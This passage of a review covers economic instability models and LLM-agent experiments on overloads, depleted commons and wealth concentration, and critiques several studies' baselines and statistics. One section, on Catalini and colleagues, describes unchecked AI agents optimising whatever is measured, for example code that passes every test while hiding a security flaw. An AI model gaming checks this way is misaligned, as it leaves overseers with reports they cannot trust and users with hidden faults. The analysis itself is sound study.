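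At the equilibrium price, both methods give the same forecast and differ only in the fee, so most farmers choose the free, naive one. The share who do is 1/(1 + exp(−β × fee)). The equilibrium becomes unstable once this share passes (1 + d/s)/2, which is 68.5% in the example. With a fee of 1, that happens at a β of about 0.78.

Beyond that point the price starts to swing. The naive farmers' errors grow until the good forecast is worth its fee. Enough farmers then buy it to bring the price back towards equilibrium, where the free forecast looks just as good, so they stop paying. For many high values of β the price never settles into a repeating pattern. Hommes shows such a path at β = 5.

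The proof requires that the market be unstable when all farmers are naive, and that the good forecast carry a fee. If s is smaller than d, or if the fee is zero, the equilibrium is stable at every β. The risk of instability also doesn't rise steadily with β. At infinite β, all the farmers buy the forecast in the same period, and the price reaches its equilibrium exactly and stays there, but even the smallest random shock restarts the swings.

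AI agents could face a similar choice if a careful forecast needs an expensive model and a rough one is nearly free. But Brock and Hommes assume that the expensive forecast is perfect, which requires knowing what all the other farmers believe. Trading never stops in their model, so their result is about erratic prices rather than collapse.

### Learning to play complicated games

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied agents with many more options. Two players each have 50 possible moves, with payoffs that are drawn at random and stay fixed while the players learn.

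Each player keeps a score for every move. Each round, the player multiplies the old score by 1 − α, where α is the rate of forgetting, and adds what the move would earn against the opponent's current mix of moves. The logit rule turns the scores into probabilities. If one move pays one cent more than another every round, its lead eventually grows to 1/α cents, so long memory magnifies small advantages. The ratio α/β largely determines whether play settles down.

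Players' strategies converge when they forget quickly and one player's gain is the other's loss, but cycle or become chaotic when players have long memories and unrelated payoffs. A move can be a player's favourite for a while and then fall to a probability of 10⁻⁷². Total payoffs alternate between quiet spells and bursts of large changes, which Galla and Farmer compare to the clustered volatility of financial markets.

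Slower adjustment doesn't remove this kind of instability. Galla and Farmer calculate the boundary between stable and unstable learning in a limit where α and β both shrink towards zero while their ratio stays fixed. Players in this limit adjust in tiny steps but can still fail to settle. Smaller steps prevent the stallholders from overshooting, which happens because too many of them move at once. In the random games, each player's change alters what is best for the opponent, whose response alters what is best for the first player, and smaller steps only slow this cycle. A market designer who limits how often agents may act could therefore prevent overshooting without making the agents' strategies converge.

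Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the calculation to any number of players, p. If payoffs are unrelated, learning settles only when

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where e is about 2.718 and the threshold assumes the paper's scaling of payoffs. The ratio must exceed 1.6 for two players and 16.5 for 101 players. In competitive games, where payoffs are negatively correlated, the range of settings that leads to a stable outcome vanishes as the number of players grows.

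This formula holds for games with infinitely many moves. Computing power limited the simulations to five players with four moves each, and at that size learning settled over a wider range than the formula predicts. Both papers also use a single family of learning rules and assume that players know what their unused moves would have earned.

The random payoffs matter most for markets because real markets have structure, such as buyers who prefer low prices. A result about typical random games therefore can't show that a particular market is unstable. Galla and Farmer note that learning rates estimated from experiments with people fall near or inside the chaotic region, although most of those experiments used simple games. To apply the theory to LLM agents, researchers would first have to estimate α and β from the agents' choices.

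### Removing the slack

Optimisation can also destabilise an economy by cutting spare time and stock that look wasteful. *Timeliness criticality in complex systems* (Moran, Romeijnders and colleagues, 2024) models how delays spread through a network when each activity has a time buffer to absorb some lateness.

Suppose each workshop in a production line adds a random delay of either zero or two days, averaging one day, and has a buffer that absorbs part of any lateness it inherits. With a buffer of 1.1 days, average lateness stays under a week however long the line is. With a buffer of 0.9 days, lateness grows by about a tenth of a day per workshop and reaches roughly 100 days after a thousand workshops. Cutting each buffer by about five hours is therefore enough to stop the line from recovering. In a network, a workshop often has to wait for the latest of several suppliers, so a buffer that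 is large enough for a single line may be too small.

Moran and colleagues find a tipping point of this kind in their network model, including when they run it on real production networks. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) explains that delays die out on their own when buffers are above a critical size and accumulate without limit when buffers are below it. Near the critical size, delays spread in avalanches. The review adds that short-sighted cost-cutting by individual firms may push a whole system past the tipping point, and it compares buffers to the capital that regulators make banks hold.

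That last step is an interpretation, because researchers choose the buffer size in the model. The results describe what happens when buffers shrink, but they don't establish that competing firms would shrink them that far. Firms plausibly have an incentive to do so, because a firm that cuts its own buffer keeps the whole saving while its customers bear part of the delay.

### Seven small models and one scarce resource

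Experiments with language models have begun to test whether cleverer agents produce worse collective outcomes. They use the El Farol problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur introduced in 1994. N people decide independently whether to go to a bar with room for C. Going is worthwhile only if the bar isn't too full, so any prediction that everyone shares will be wrong. The bar's capacity is the same every round, unlike fish stocks, which shrink with overuse.

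In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for a resource with a capacity of one to six. The agents ran on small, old models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters, because Johnson wanted models that could run in a car or on a medical device without an internet connection.

Each round, a model takes the recent demand as a string of digits and predicts the next digit. The program adds up the probabilities that the model gives to demand at or below the capacity, C. A "follower" tries to use the resource with roughly this total probability, and an "anti-follower" does the opposite. If this total is 10%, a pure follower tries 10% of the time and a pure anti-follower 90%. An agent scores a point for using the resource when demand is within capacity or for holding back when it isn't, and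 loses a point otherwise.

Johnson compared five populations. The agents in the simplest one flip weighted coins. The others are identical models that learn, different models that don't learn, different models that learn, and different models that learn and form tribes with similar agents. Johnson calculated the results for the coin-flippers and the identical learners, and simulated the other three with 20 seeds of 500 rounds at each capacity.

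When C/N was below about 0.5, the coin-flippers overloaded the resource least and the identical learners overloaded it most. Above 0.5, the two populations that mixed different models and let them learn did best, with almost no overloads. Johnson concludes that sophistication hurts when resources are scarce and helps when they are plentiful.

The comparison has a serious flaw. The coin-flippers try to use the resource with probability C/N, which makes average demand equal to capacity. The language-model agents know neither C nor N. A fairer simple baseline would be agents that know nothing and toss a fair coin. The binomial formula gives the overload rates for both kinds of coin-flipper among seven independent agents:

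| Capacity C | C/N | Coin weighted to C/N | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 34% | 1% |

Agents that flip fair coins reproduce Johnson's pattern without any intelligence, with a crossover near 0.5 and almost no overload when capacity is plentiful. Their average demand is 3.5 whatever the capacity, so they overload a small resource and leave much of a large one idle. Johnson reports that average demand in the tribal population also stays around three to four when capacity is plentiful. The crossover may therefore depend more on whether agents adjust their demand to capacity than on how sophisticated they are.

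This also changes the practical advice. Johnson suggests that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give all the cars identical cheap firmware. That would work well if someone programmed the firmware to make each car try to charge with probability 2/7, and updated that probability whenever a car joined or left. If the firmware tossed a fair coin instead, more than two cars would try to charge at once 77% of the time, rather than 32%.

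The comparison between agents with and without tribes is sounder, because neither population has the right answer built in and both use the same seeds. At C = 2, tribes reduced the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points. The agents typically split into two opposing blocs of three, with one agent left over, which prevented all seven from rushing in together. When capacity was plentiful, tribes made overload slightly worse. Johnson programmed the rules for joining and leaving tribes, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would form tribes unprompted.

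At C = 1, the favoured tribal agents won 84.2% of the time, while the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. Johnson presents this as individuals profiting from collective failure, but an agent also wins by holding back during an overload. The resource worked in only 8.5% of rounds, so no agent could have used it successfully more often than that. At least 75.7 of the 84.2 percentage points must therefore come from rounds in which the winner did not use the resource. Such wins are of little use to a device that needs to charge or send an alert. The overload rate is also close to the 94% expected if every agent decided by tossing a fair coin.

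### Do larger models do worse?

Johnson cites a companion paper, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), as evidence that the problem isn't limited to small models. Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments with three or four agents over 30 to 100 rounds, and removed the information gap by telling the agents both the number of agents (N) and the capacity (C). With four agents and room for two, the large models (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models from the same companies. Agents that chose at random, each going with probability C/N, would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

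This baseline is again less neutral than it looks, because Mori and Johnson told the agents to maximise their own scores, not to avoid overloads. With four agents, an agent that goes wins if at most one of the other three goes, and an agent that stays wins only if all three others go. If the others toss fair coins, going wins half the time and staying wins one time in eight, so a selfish agent would go more often. When every agent goes with probability 0.65, neither choice has an advantage and the system overloads in 57% of rounds. The small models' overload rate of 53.8% is about what self-interested play would produce, and only the large models did clearly worse.

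The gap between large and small models is uncertain. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the 43 runs varied the prompts, the source of randomness and other settings along with model size, and they give no confidence intervals. Some of their figures are also hard to reconcile. They classify 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent, large-model runs as "Aggressive". The 42 agents in that group took part in overloads in 20.6% of rounds on average. An overload requires at least three of the four agents to go, so if 72.5% of rounds were overloads, the average agent would have taken part in one in at least 54% of rounds. If the headline rate of 72.5% comes from these runs, it and the 20.6% can't both be right, even if the other 23 "Aggressive" agents never took part in an overload.

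The prompts had a larger effect than model size. With three large-model agents and room for one, overload was 25% when all the agents were told to be cautious and 89% when all were told to be optimistic. Agents told to follow trends reached 81%, and those told to do the opposite of others reached 70%. The drawback of caution is that many cautious agents almost never get the resource.

Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads mainly to agents that reason alike and act together. Their own measure of independence gives little support to this for these groups, since it was between 2.88 and 2.98 out of a maximum of 3. They warn that the measure can miss agents that all request almost constantly, but such agents don't need to coordinate to overload the system. Three agents that each independently request 80% of the time would overload it in 90% of rounds. Demand would then be steadily too high,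 rather than swinging as agents switch back and forth together, as in the logit model.

Another research team got better results with more agents. Mori and Johnson report that Takata and colleagues gave 20 LLM agents a version of the bar problem in which the agents could talk to one another, and that attendance hovered slightly above capacity. These experiments don't settle whether more capable models do worse. A direct test would give current models of different sizes the same prompts, information and goal, and then vary how strongly each agent reacts to recent payoffs.

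### Reserves that nobody measures

An overload is visible when it happens, but Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI agents could also damage an economy while its statistics improve. They reason that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and data grow, while the cost of checking the result depends on scarce human time and expertise. More and more work therefore becomes cheap for an agent to do but too expensive for a person to check.

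Where nobody checks, agents pursue whatever their developers and employers measure. An agent that writes code may pass every test and still introduce a security flaw. An automated hedge fund may earn steady returns by taking on a rare but ruinous risk. Catalini and colleagues write the amount of harmful output as

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

where L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share that humans can check, and τ is how closely the agents' behaviour matches what people want, from 0 to 1. If agents do 100 units of work, humans can check 60% and τ is 0.9, harmful output is 4 units. If the work doubles to 200 units while the checkable share falls to 30% and τ falls to 0.8, it rises to 28 units, a sevenfold increase.

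In Catalini and colleagues' model, output with hidden faults uses up resources that could otherwise go to consumption or investment, but it looks like ordinary production until the faults emerge. Measured output can therefore keep rising while the economy becomes more fragile, and the correction may be sudden because many faulty systems fail together. They give the example of the Texas power market, which was designed for short-term price efficiency, put too little value on resilience, and failed in extreme weather in 2021.

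The argument is theoretical. Catalini and colleagues assume in their model that poorly aligned, unchecked work drains the economy, but they don't estimate the size of the drain. Their historical examples predate LLM agents, so the examples illustrate the mechanism without showing that such agents will trigger it. The researchers think that investment in checking and training could keep the damage small.

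Even so, the argument identifies a weakness in how researchers judge simulated markets. A study that tracked only prices and bankruptcies would miss a loss of cash reserves, whatever its cause. For example, the Sonnet firms all survived The Crash but would have lost most of their reserves, because of the market's daily charge on cash rather than their optimising.

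## Shared resources that agents can exhaust

Fish stocks, pastures and groundwater carry over from one round to the next, unlike the seats in a crowded bar. What agents take today reduces what is left to grow back, so overuse can do lasting damage even if every agent holds back later.

### How much a stock can give

The standard model follows a stock R, such as the tonnes of fish in a lake that can hold at most K. Each round it changes by

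change in R = rR(1 − R/K) − H

where r is the growth rate and H is the total harvest. Growth is slow in an almost empty lake because few fish are left to breed, and slow in a nearly full one because the fish compete for food. To find the peak, rewrite the growth term as

rR(1 − R/K) = rK/4 − (r/K)(R − K/2)²

The squared term can't be negative, so growth never exceeds rK/4, and it reaches that value only when the lake is half full. The largest harvest that can continue forever is therefore rK/4.

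With K = 100 and r = 0.4, the limit is 10 units a round. If five agents start with a full lake and each take 2 units a round, they harvest exactly that. The stock drops to 90, then to 83.6, then ever more slowly towards 50, with about 59 units left after 22 rounds. If they each take 2.5, they harvest 12.5 units a round, more than the lake can ever regrow in one. The difference is hard to see at first, since 87.5 units remain after one round instead of 90. But the stock falls below 50 in round 11, after which growth shrinks every round, and the lake runs out in round 23.

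Taking 2 each is sustainable only if nothing goes wrong. If disease cuts the stock to 45, growth falls to 9.9, slightly less than the harvest of 10, and the gap widens until the lake is empty, in fewer than 50 rounds. If the agents take a fifth less, 1.6 each, the stock settles at 72 and recovers from any shock that leaves more than 28.

### Late reports and one large harvester

Agents can also adjust their harvest to the stock, but then it matters how old their information is. Suppose each of the five takes 3 units if the latest report puts the stock above 50, and 1 unit otherwise. Starting from a full lake, the outcomes are:

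| Age of the report | What happens to the stock |
|---|---|
| Current | Falls to about 50, then stays between 45 and 55 |
| Three rounds | Swings between about 29 and 65 |
| Six rounds | Runs out in round 15 |

The agents follow the same rule in every row. When their reports are six rounds old, they keep taking 15 units a round until fewer than 5 are left, and by then even the smaller harvest is more than the lake can supply.

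The lake responds only to the total harvest, but how agents divide it determines who can stop a decline. When five agents take 2.5 each, any one of them can bring the total back to 10 by taking nothing, which is enough if the stock is still above 50. When one agent takes 11, the other four can't stop the decline even if they all take nothing.

On the other hand, a large harvester has more reason to conserve. An agent that takes a fifth of the catch bears roughly a fifth of the future loss from overfishing, while one that takes nearly everything bears nearly all of it. A selfish agent with such a large share should therefore limit its catch, provided it considers future harvests.

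### GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of whether language models look ahead. For 12 simulated months, five copies of one model share a resource as fishers on a lake, shepherds on a pasture, or factory owners who pollute a river. Each month they choose their harvests privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it.

All three scenarios use the same arithmetic, which differs from that of the model above. Whatever the agents leave doubles by the next month, up to 100 units, and the resource collapses if it falls below 5. Starting from a full stock, five agents can take 10 units each a month indefinitely. If they take 12 each, the stock goes from 100 to 80 to 40, and the third month's harvest empties it.

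Each model had 15 runs, five in each scenario. GPT-4o made the resource last the full year in eight runs, Claude 3 Opus in seven, GPT-4-turbo in six, Qwen-110B in three and GPT-4 in one. Llama 3 8B took everything in the first month every time. The fishery was the easiest scenario, possibly because the agents had only one quantity to track.

Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor foresight. When they asked models to choose a harvest alone, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Scores on this test correlated closely with how long each model's resource lasted. Conversation also helped preserve the resource. Without it, the more successful models overused the resource by 22%.

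The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. The resource lasted four months longer on average with this addition. They call the idea universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gives agents the sustainable amount, which many models struggled to calculate, so the improvement may come as much from having that number as from moral reasoning. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses GovSim to test a method of coordination, leaves the sentence out because it would give agents the reasoning that the method is supposed to produce.

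Cooperation was also fragile. When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, successful runs fell from eight out of 15 to five. That difference could be due to chance, but harvests also became clearly more unequal.

### Whether newer models do better

The models tested in GovSim are all more than two years old. The closest recent repetition is *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), which tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. The lake works as before, but each agent now needs to eat 7 units a round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and leaves for good when they run out.

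In the easy version, the lake can supply 50 units a round and the five agents need 35. The lake lasted all 12 rounds, with at least one agent still active, in 72.5% of 40 runs, and nobody starved in 52.5%. The 72.5% figure is more comparable to GovSim's survival rate, which was 53.3% for the best single model. Rehm's figure is an average over eight models, several of them small, so newer models seem to manage better. The comparison slightly favors the newer models because Rehm used only the fishery. The lake still failed to last in more than a quarter of the runs, although it could have fed everyone.

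In the hardest version, the lake's capacity shrinks to 56 units, so it can supply 28 a round, enough for exactly four agents. Without laws, at least one agent starved or the lake failed in all 40 runs. When the agents could write and vote on their own laws, one run out of 40 avoided both outcomes. In the easy version, such laws raised the share of runs without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, but that gain is no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for six comparisons.

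The agents often proposed laws to expel a member, which might have worked when food was short, but then voted them down. Across all three versions of the game, such a law passed only 1.6% of the time if a trial run showed which agent would be expelled. Rehm also had the agents vote on two versions of one law. The first expelled an agent immediately, so the trial run showed which one, and it passed 8% of the time. The second delayed the expulsion to a later round, so the trial run showed no effect, and it passed 55% of the time.

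Two changes raised the success rate in the hardest version. Extended reasoning, where a model works through the problem at length before answering, raised the number of successful runs from one to 11 out of 40, but the group removed members in all 11. By Rehm's measure, a community can "survive intact" after removing members, as long as nobody starved. A shared treasury of 100 units also produced 11 successes, ten of them with all five agents still present. The lake falls short by at most 7 units a round, so 100 units would cover the gap for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts. The other 29 communities had enough in reserve to feed everyone if they had looked after the lake, but they still failed.

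*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests the rK/4 limit directly. Four copies of one model run households that share an energy reserve, which holds 60 kWh and regrows by the same formula as the lake. Together the households need 11 kWh a round from it. The researchers varied only the growth rate, which set the maximum regrowth per round at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh. The agents could not communicate or see what the others took, and nobody told them when the run would end. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, with ten runs of 24 rounds for each model at each growth rate.

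All three models preserved the reserve at the two higher growth rates and overdrew it at the two lower ones. At the lowest rate, the average reserve dropped below half its capacity, where regrowth is fastest, within five to seven rounds. The agents could have avoided this by switching off some of their own demand. At the second-lowest rate, the reserve fell short by only 1 kWh a round, out of a total night-time demand of 40 kWh.

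Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe the agents as behaving like impatient optimisers. The researchers calculated that self-interested households would preserve the reserve in every condition if they valued each round 95% as much as the one before. At 90%, the households would deplete it in both scarce conditions, much as the language models did.

The results also fit a simpler explanation, that each household draws exactly what it needs and ignores the reserve. The reserve opens at 30 kWh, half of its capacity, so four such households would also preserve it at the two higher growth rates and drain it at the two lower ones. Preserving it at the higher rates therefore took no restraint. At the lowest rate, requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the maximum regrowth across the three models, or about 11.1 kWh, which is almost exactly what the households needed. Averages for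 individual models ranged from 1.04 to 1.48 times the maximum regrowth, so they didn't all follow this rule. But the experiment can't easily distinguish an agent that undervalues the future from one that doesn't consider it.

GovSim's original finding has therefore held in a weaker form. Newer models more often preserve an abundant resource, but they still tend to exhaust one that can't meet their needs. None of these studies includes the strongest models of autumn 2026.

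### When one agent can take everything

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gives one agent more power than the other three. The four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds, and what they leave doubles, as in GovSim. Ordinary agents can take up to $30 a round. A "boss" has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also moves last and can take everything that remains. Borah ran each version five times per model, and these are the numbers of runs that lasted all 12 rounds for six of the eleven models:

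| Model | Equal power | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The high scores under equal power don't mean these models have solved GovSim, because the two games have different payoffs. In Borah's game, an agent's payoff each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the pool, so the group earns the most by never harvesting. GovSim's agents earn only what they harvest.

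The results with a king are harder to explain away, because even a selfish king should conserve the pool. Suppose the other three take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who seizes all of it earns 25 points and ends the game. A king who takes $15 earns 20 points and the pool recovers fully, so he can earn 240 points by doing the same for 12 rounds. The best selfish plan is to conserve the pool until the final round and then seize everything. In the surviving runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king does roughly that.

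As king, GPT-4o-mini took 96% of what remained, on average, and ended every game in the first round. Yet when Borah asked the models to choose between taking the maximum at once and harvesting sustainably for a higher total, all six picked the sustainable option at least 92% of the time. Picking the better plan in a quiz did not mean a model would follow it in the game. Reasoning models were no more reliable as a group, since o3 did comparatively well with a king but o4-mini did worst under equal power.

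Each model had only five runs per condition, but the overall pattern is clear. Across these six models, 27 of 30 runs survived under equal power, compared with seven of 30 with a king.

### Five services on one server

A resource can also fail its users without running down. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power, which is fully available again each round. The agents provide image, text, video, code and voice services, and each requests between 2 and 8 units. If the total, S, exceeds 20, each agent receives only

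request × (20/S)²

Because of the square, the server wastes capacity when overloaded. Requests that total 40 yield only 10 units.

Under this rule, an agent always gets more computing power by asking for more, within the permitted range and whatever the others do. If all five ask for 4, each gets 4. If one then raises its request to 8, it gets 5.6 and the others drop to 2.8 each. But if all five ask for 8, each gets only 2, the same as if they had all asked for the minimum.

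Huang and colleagues tried three prompts. The first told agents to put their own task ahead of avoiding overload, the second reversed that order, and the third didn't rank the two goals. The second and third worked better than the first, but none eliminated overload. The researchers report that some agents refused to reduce their requests and counted on others to do so, even though every agent saw a report on the overload after each round.

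Each prompt had only three repetitions of five rounds, which left the agents little time to learn. The agents also could not communicate, so even one that wanted to avoid overload had to guess what the other four would request, and this guessing may have caused some of the waste. Because the server returns to full capacity each round, the waste lowers output but does not cause a collapse.

### Agents that must earn their energy

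Agents can also die out while resources are plentiful if they don't do the work that keeps them alive. The company Emergence AI reported such a case from a round of simulated towns in spring 2026, each with ten agents that needed energy to survive. A GPT-5 mini town died within seven days through inaction, a Grok town died within four, and a Claude town survived intact. Asking agents to consume less could help a village that overfishes its lake, but it would not get a neglected town's work done. These are the company's own results, and a single town can't show how often a model would fail, however many agents live in it.

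In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) studied similar pressures in 24 separate worlds, each with six agents and a limit of 25 days. Every agent starts with 38 units of energy, uses 3 a day to keep operating and 0.08 each time it calls its language model, and shuts down when it runs out. Agents earn energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, which a program checks. Three puzzles are available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents can send messages, vote and give energy to one another, but they are not instructed to trade, lend or cooperate.

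In the 12 main worlds, there was enough work to keep everyone alive. Six agents together used about 29 units of energy a day, and the daily puzzles were worth 70. But the agents solved only 62 puzzles across all 12 worlds, earning 944 units, while their 18,349 model calls used about 1,468. The average agent lasted 11 days. An agent that did nothing and never called its model would have lasted 12. The agents ran short because they used more energy thinking and talking than they earned, not because they had exhausted a shared supply.

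The agents developed an economy of sorts before they died. They made 86 transfers in the 12 main worlds, totalling 135 units of energy, though two of those worlds had none. Thirty-four transfers went to agents that did not have enough energy for their next daily charge, and in 30 of those cases the recipient survived it. Across all 24 worlds, Zhang and Shang also confirmed 20 loans that were repaid and several cases where an agent traded its vote for access to work. They conclude that such relations can arise without economic instructions. This claim is reasonable if it refers to strategy, because the researchers supplied the tools for working, voting and transferring energy, and the agents decided how to use them.

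Zhang and Shang also ran one world without puzzles. Its agents talked and held elections but never gave one another energy, which the researchers take as a sign that exchange depends on production. The evidence for this is thin, because the agents may not have shared energy only because nobody needed any. All six still had energy left when they shut down, which happened because they had used up a separate allowance of model calls.

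In a better-controlled comparison, agents in four worlds could still see and transfer their energy, but running out no longer shut them down. They made one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where running out shut agents down. But removing the instruction to survive hardly changed how often agents rescued one another. The agents seem to have responded more to the consequences built into the world than to the wording of their prompts.

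Agents still competed for work in the four worlds where energy had no consequences. They made 36 promises of access to puzzles and kept nine. In the main experiment, Zhang and Shang compared worlds where the winner of an election assigned the puzzles with worlds where the winner had no such power and a program assigned them at random. When winners assigned the puzzles, there were fewer days without any work assigned, and the longest time any agent went without work was shorter. Winners also assigned more puzzles to themselves, and energy became more unequal. The inequality measure counts dead agents as owning nothing, so part of that increase may reflect who was still alive.

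## Unequal resources and the concentration of wealth

Wealth can end up with a single agent even if all agents are equally skilled and every trade is fair. The simplest demonstration is the yard-sale model, which Anirban Chakraborti proposed in 2002. Two agents meet at random and toss a fair coin for a fixed fraction of the poorer one's wealth. The toss represents pricing mistakes, in which one side overpays or undercharges.

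*An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model* (2014) explains that the stake depends on the poorer agent's wealth so that neither side has a strategic reason to refuse a trade. If the loser instead paid a fraction of its own wealth, a rich agent would risk more than it could win from a poorer one and would avoid trading with it.

### Fair bets with a typical loss

Suppose an agent with $100 and one with $1,000 bet 20% of the poorer agent's wealth, or $20, on a coin toss. The toss multiplies the poorer agent's wealth by 1.2 or 0.8. These average 1, so the bet is fair. But one win and one loss, in either order, leave the agent with 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of what it had. The square root of 0.96 is about 0.98, so the agent typically loses about 2% of its wealth per trade.

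If the poorer agent keeps meeting richer partners and wins exactly half of 100 tosses, it has 13% of its starting wealth left. It needs at least 56 wins to come out ahead, and the chance of that is about 14%. Average wealth across many such agents doesn't fall, because a few very lucky ones gain enormously. The $1,000 agent risks only 2% of its wealth on the same toss, so its typical loss is about 0.02% per toss.

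Börgers and Greengard (2023), in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, give a short proof of where this leads. Write each agent's wealth as a share of the total, and add up the squares of the shares. If two agents with shares x and y toss for an amount w, the average of the two possible outcomes is

x² + y² + 2w²

So every trade raises the expected sum of squares by 2w². But the sum can never exceed 1, its value when one agent owns everything, so the stakes must shrink towards zero. Since any two agents can meet again, all but one must end up with almost nothing to stake. Four equal agents start with a sum of 0.25. A trade with a stake of at least 1% of total wealth raises the sum by at least 0.0002 on average, so the expected number of such trades is at most 3,750, however long the market runs.

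Economists and physicists call this process wealth condensation. Each agent's chance of ending up with all the wealth equals its starting share. If A starts with $60 and B and C with $12 each, A's chance is 60/84, or 71%. Börgers and Greengard add that an agent does not change this chance by staking less.

Total wealth stays the same, but the amount traded shrinks. Two agents with $100 each toss a coin for $20, while agents with $199 and $1 toss for 20 cents. *Development of Econophysics* (2021) describes the market as stopping once nobody will trade with a pauper. Strictly, an agent that loses a fraction of its wealth always has something left, so trades continue but their value shrinks toward zero.

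Smaller stakes slow the concentration of wealth. *Limiting risk to reduce inequality* (2025) finds that limiting what each agent risks reduces concentration in a version of the model that also has a protection factor. In the basic model, cutting the stake from 20% to 5% reduces the typical loss from 2% a trade to 0.125%, but wealth still condenses eventually. *Yard-Sale exchange on networks* (2012) reports that biasing the coin toss in favour of the poorer agent may not prevent this either. With 20% stakes, an agent that always faces richer partners has to win more than 55% of its tosses before its typical wealth grows.

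### Redistribution against advantage

*Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2015) adds two opposing forces to the yard-sale model. A wealth tax takes the same fraction of every agent's wealth and redistributes the proceeds equally. A "wealth-attained advantage" biases the coin flip towards the richer agent, in proportion to the gap in wealth.

While the coin is fair, any tax prevents condensation, because everyone's equal share of the proceeds keeps them above zero. With an advantage for the rich, there is a threshold. Let τ be the strength of redistribution and ζ the strength of the advantage, both relative to the amount of trading. If ζ is no greater than τ, no single agent keeps a noticeable share of a large economy. If ζ is greater, the richest agent's share is

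s = 1 − τ/ζ

Boghosian and colleagues found this by solving their equations numerically, and it held to eight significant digits. A rough calculation shows where it comes from. The calculation measures wealth in multiples of the average and assumes that each agent makes one trade a round, for a fraction f of the poorer side's wealth, and then pays tax at rate t. It also assumes that the richer side's chance of winning exceeds its chance of losing by e times the difference in wealth between the two sides.

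An agent with w average fortunes, far more than anyone else, leads its partners by about w. If its share of everything is s, the others average 1 − s each, so a typical stake is f(1 − s). The rich agent's expected gain is ew × f(1 − s) and its tax is tw. If ef is less than t, the tax is larger at any level of wealth. Otherwise the agent grows until its partners have too little left to stake, which happens at

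s = 1 − t/(ef)

This is the same formula, with ζ = e/f and τ = t/f².

Suppose stakes are 20% and an agent that is richer than its opponent by the average agent's wealth wins 52.5% of its tosses, so e is 5%. The threshold is then a tax of 1% of wealth per round. With a tax of 0.8%, the richest agent ends up with a fifth of all wealth. At 0.5% it ends up with half, and at 0.1% with nine tenths. These figures are only illustrative, because the exact result applies to very small trades among very many agents. In simulations with 64 to 512 agents, the richest agent's share followed the predicted curve, although the threshold was less sharp in the smaller populations.

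Past the threshold, the richest agent's share of wealth rises gradually from zero, because the richer agent's advantage disappears when two agents are equally wealthy. In an earlier model, Moukarzel and colleagues gave the richer agent a fixed advantage however small its lead, and the economy jumped straight to a single owner. A regulator watching the largest fortune would therefore have some warning in the gradual case but hardly any in the sudden one.

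### A model where trade spreads wealth

Bouchaud and Mézard (2000), in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about trade. In their model, luck with investments concentrates wealth and trade spreads it out again. If everyone trades with everyone, an agent's wealth W changes according to

dW/dt = ηW + J(W̄ − W)

where η is a random return with variance 2σ², J is the rate at which agents spend on one another's products, and W̄ is average wealth. An agent richer than average spends more than it earns, so trade pulls it back towards the average.

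The result is a Pareto distribution, in which the share of agents with more than a large amount w falls in proportion to w raised to the power −μ. Here

μ = 1 + J/σ²

Wealth condenses when μ is below 1, meaning that a few agents own a sizeable share of all wealth even in an enormous population. In this version μ can't fall below 1, since J/σ² is never negative. When Bouchaud and Mézard simulated agents with about four trading partners each, wealth condensed once J/σ² fell below about 0.3. If investment luck varies by 10% over a year, which they consider reasonable, wealth would condense only if agents spent less than about 0.3% of their wealth a year on one another. In a large population arranged in a chain, where agents trade only with their neighbours, wealth always condenses.

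More trading partners therefore make the economy in Bouchaud and Mézard's model more equal, because connections carry a steady flow of spending from rich agents to poorer ones. In The Crash, by contrast, letting buyers compare more sellers helped to bankrupt firms because it allowed the cheapest firm to take every customer.

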